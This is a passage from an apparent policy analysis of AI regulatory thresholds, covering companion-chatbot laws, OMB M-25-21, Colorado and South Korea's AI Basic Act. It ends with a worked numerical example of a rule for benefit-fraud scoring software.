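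California strengthened its rules on 10 September 2026 with SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reports that the law sets time limits for minors and requires operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the law. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections for minors. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) adds that California now requires yearly child-safety assessments and independent audits. This restores, at least for children, the outside checks that legislators removed from SB 243.

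About a dozen states had companion-chatbot laws by mid-2026, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*. Two of these laws, Oregon's and Washington's, apply from 1 January 2027 (Mayer Brown, *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026).

A regulator can check a chatbot's function before release by using it, whereas counting users means waiting for the company's data. But most of the American duties concern children, crisis messages and chatbots posing as human. If an adult in New York gradually gives up friends for a chatbot, the app has to remind them that the chatbot isn't a person, but it may otherwise carry on as before.

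California has applied the same approach to feeds. A law signed with SB 1119 requires platforms to withhold "addictive" features, such as infinite scrolling and autoplay, from users under 16 or keep those users off the platform. The law applies without proof that a particular feed causes harm. Lecher reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, considers the definition of these features so broad that the law effectively bans under-16s from social media.

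### Effects on decisions

To cover administrative influence, legislators can base thresholds on how much an output contributes to a decision and how much the decision matters to the person concerned. US federal agencies, Colorado and South Korea do this. The federal rule is memorandum M-25-21 from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB).

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
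| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | AI output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety | Test before use, assess impact, monitor, provide human oversight and a way to appeal | Issued in April 2025; agencies had until April 2026 to adopt the required practices |
| Colorado's replacement law | Technology that processes personal data materially influences an important decision about someone, such as a job or loan | Disclosure and record-keeping | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
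| South Korea's AI Basic Act, high-impact AI | AI in a listed area, such as hiring, loans or public services, may significantly affect life, safety or basic rights | Manage risks, explain results, provide human oversight, keep records | In force since 22 January 2026, with at least a year before any fines |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, compute threshold | Training took at least 10^26 operations | Assess and reduce risks, monitor for incidents, report to the ministry | As above |

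M-25-21 takes almost the opposite approach to a compute threshold. Its definition of AI includes systems with few parameters or little training data, but excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A federal fraud-scoring model trained on a laptop could therefore be high-impact. However, the memorandum binds only federal agencies, and American states run many benefits themselves, including unemployment insurance.

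A system needs to meet only one of South Korea's two triggers. A frontier model can qualify through compute, and a small fraud-scoring model can qualify through its effect on people's rights. X's feed ranker would probably qualify through neither, because the listed areas don't include social media. South Korea also uses a user count for a minor purpose, requiring foreign AI companies with an average of a million daily users in the country to appoint a local representative.

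The hardest part of an effects test is deciding how much an output must contribute. SB 947, a bill California's legislature passed in 2026, uses two standards. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, explain that it would forbid employers to rely "solely" on an automated system when disciplining or dismissing someone. Employers that rely on one "primarily" would need a person to corroborate the result. The governor had not signed or vetoed the bill when they wrote in mid-September.

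"Solely" is the easiest of these standards to avoid, since a manager can glance at each result before approving it. "Primarily" and M-25-21's "principal basis" are stricter, but an agency could still list other factors and call the score one of many. Colorado's "materially influences" is the hardest to avoid, but it also covers more systems that have little effect on decisions.

Officials' behaviour is better evidence of a score's influence than the form. If they investigate 95 per cent of the claims that the score flags and 1 per cent of the rest, the score is the main basis for investigation, whatever the agency writes in its documents. But only the agency has those figures, and only after using the system for some time. Before launch, it would have to rely on test cases with altered scores.

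### Federal pre-emption

A federal law could override, or pre-empt, all of these state rules. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for legislation to override many of them, with an exception for child safety. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and in late October 2026 LaCasse still described the states' chatbot laws as a response to the lack of federal action.

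Pre-emption therefore doesn't appear to have changed the laws on companion chatbots. Federal pressure may have mattered more in Colorado, since the president's order criticised the state's original AI law by name five months before the state replaced it, though the law also had critics within Colorado. Any future federal law would probably threaten Colorado's rules on decisions more than New York's protections for children.

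### Six triggers and six systems

The table applies one version of each trigger to the six test cases. Generality means the EU's definition of a general-purpose model, compute means 10^25 FLOP, and intended use means the EU's high-risk list. Reach means 100,000 monthly users, a figure borrowed from China but applied here to any software. Function means a hypothetical list of jobs: deciding on benefits or choosing claimants to investigate, ranking posts, persuading voters, advising voters, and providing companionship. Effect means a substantial change in what people believe, choose or receive.

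| System | Generality | Compute | Intended use | Reach | Function | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit-fraud score | No | No | Yes | Depends on who counts as a user | Yes | Yes, if officials follow it |
| Platform feed ranker | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Small model tuned to persuade, talking to voters | Probably | No | Yes | Only if voters reply | Yes | Only if voters reply |
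| Companion chatbot | Probably, through its model | Only with a top-tier model | Usually not | If popular | Yes | Uncertain |
| Voter questionnaire with fixed scoring | No | No | No, because it isn't AI | If popular | Yes | Possible |
| Frontier model with a few expert users | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Function thresholds classify these systems most clearly, partly because the list was written with them in mind. The list would not cover a new kind of influential system until legislators added it, just as the EU's high-risk list does not cover companion chatbots now. Thresholds based on reach, function or effect all miss the frontier model in the last row, so they couldn't replace compute thresholds in a law about bioweapons.

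The fraud score's reach is hard to classify because the people who use the system aren't the people it affects. If 30 officials use a program that scores 400,000 claimants, its reach is 30 under a law that counts users. Counting everyone scored gives 400,000, but most of them get low scores and never notice. Counting only the people flagged comes closer to measuring the harm, but an agency could then reduce its count by flagging fewer people, or delay an unfavourable classification until the first year's results are in.

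The number of people scored is probably the best trigger. It overstates the harm, but an agency knows its caseload in advance and can't easily change it. The agency can then be required to report how many people it flagged and how many of those flags were wrong.

The feed ranker's effect is also hard to classify, because experiments found political effects on X but not on Facebook, and on X only when people switched the ranked feed on. A trigger based on proven effects could therefore cover X and exclude Facebook, or its coverage of X could depend on which users the researchers studied. Detecting small shifts in opinion also takes very large experiments, which usually only platforms can run.

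If a threshold depends on a demonstrated effect, a company can stay below it by never running the experiment that would show one. Legislators could avoid this by basing the threshold on function and reach, and requiring companies that meet it to measure effects. A platform that ranks posts for millions of people would then have to test its ranker, whether or not anyone had already shown an effect.

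### A combined rule, tested with numbers

A hypothetical law could cover any software that grants, reduces, stops or reclaims public benefits, or that chooses claimants to investigate, if the agency expects it to process at least 10,000 claims a year. The software could be a trained model or a set of handwritten rules. Before relying on it, the agency would have to test it and publish the error rates, including those for different groups.

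A regional office handles 60,000 claims a year. Its fraud score flags 5 per cent of them, and investigators find a real problem in 30 per cent of the flagged claims. While they investigate, the office suspends payments of €250 a week for six weeks. If it skipped the test and simply started, the yearly result would be:

- Claims flagged: 60,000 × 0.05 = 3,000
- Flagged without good reason: 3,000 × 0.70 = 2,100
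- Money temporarily withheld from those claimants: 2,100 × 6 × €250 = €3.15 million

Before it buys the software, the office knows from its caseload that it is above the threshold. It could test the score by checking 1,000 randomly chosen claims, but the score would flag only about 50 of them, 35 wrongly, which is too few to compare men with women reliably. It would do better to run the score for three months and investigate the flagged claims without suspending anyone's payments. That would produce about 750 flags, 525 of them wrong. At five hours each, the investigations would take 3,750 hours, or roughly a year's work for two officials.

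A vendor could avoid the rule by selling only to small customers. If it sold the same score to 40 towns that each handle 4,000 claims a year, no town would reach 10,000, but together they would process 160,000 claims and wrongly flag 5,600 a year at the same rates. The law should therefore add up the claims across all of a vendor's customers. This would also make testing easier, because the 40 towns together would collect 525 wrong flags in about five weeks, while one town would need almost four years.

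The rule would have covered Robodebt, since the scheme's caseload was far above the threshold and the rule applies whether or not software counts as AI. The rule would still work better if someone outside the agency checked the test.

The rule would also cover some harmless software. For example, a program that raises every pension by 2 per cent each January grants benefits to a great many people. Including it would add little work, because the duty depends on how complicated the software is to test, and this program could be checked quickly against a few hundred hand calculations.

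The minimum count creates a more serious false negative, because it would exempt a single town that wrote its own program for 4,000 claims. About 140 of the town's residents a year would wrongly lose six weeks of payments, and each would lose €1,500, the same as a claimant in the larger region. A legislature could address this by dropping the minimum count for software that stops or suspends payments before an official has looked at the case, and keeping it for software that only recommends whom to check. The town would then have to test its program too, because it suspends payments as soon as the score flags a claim.
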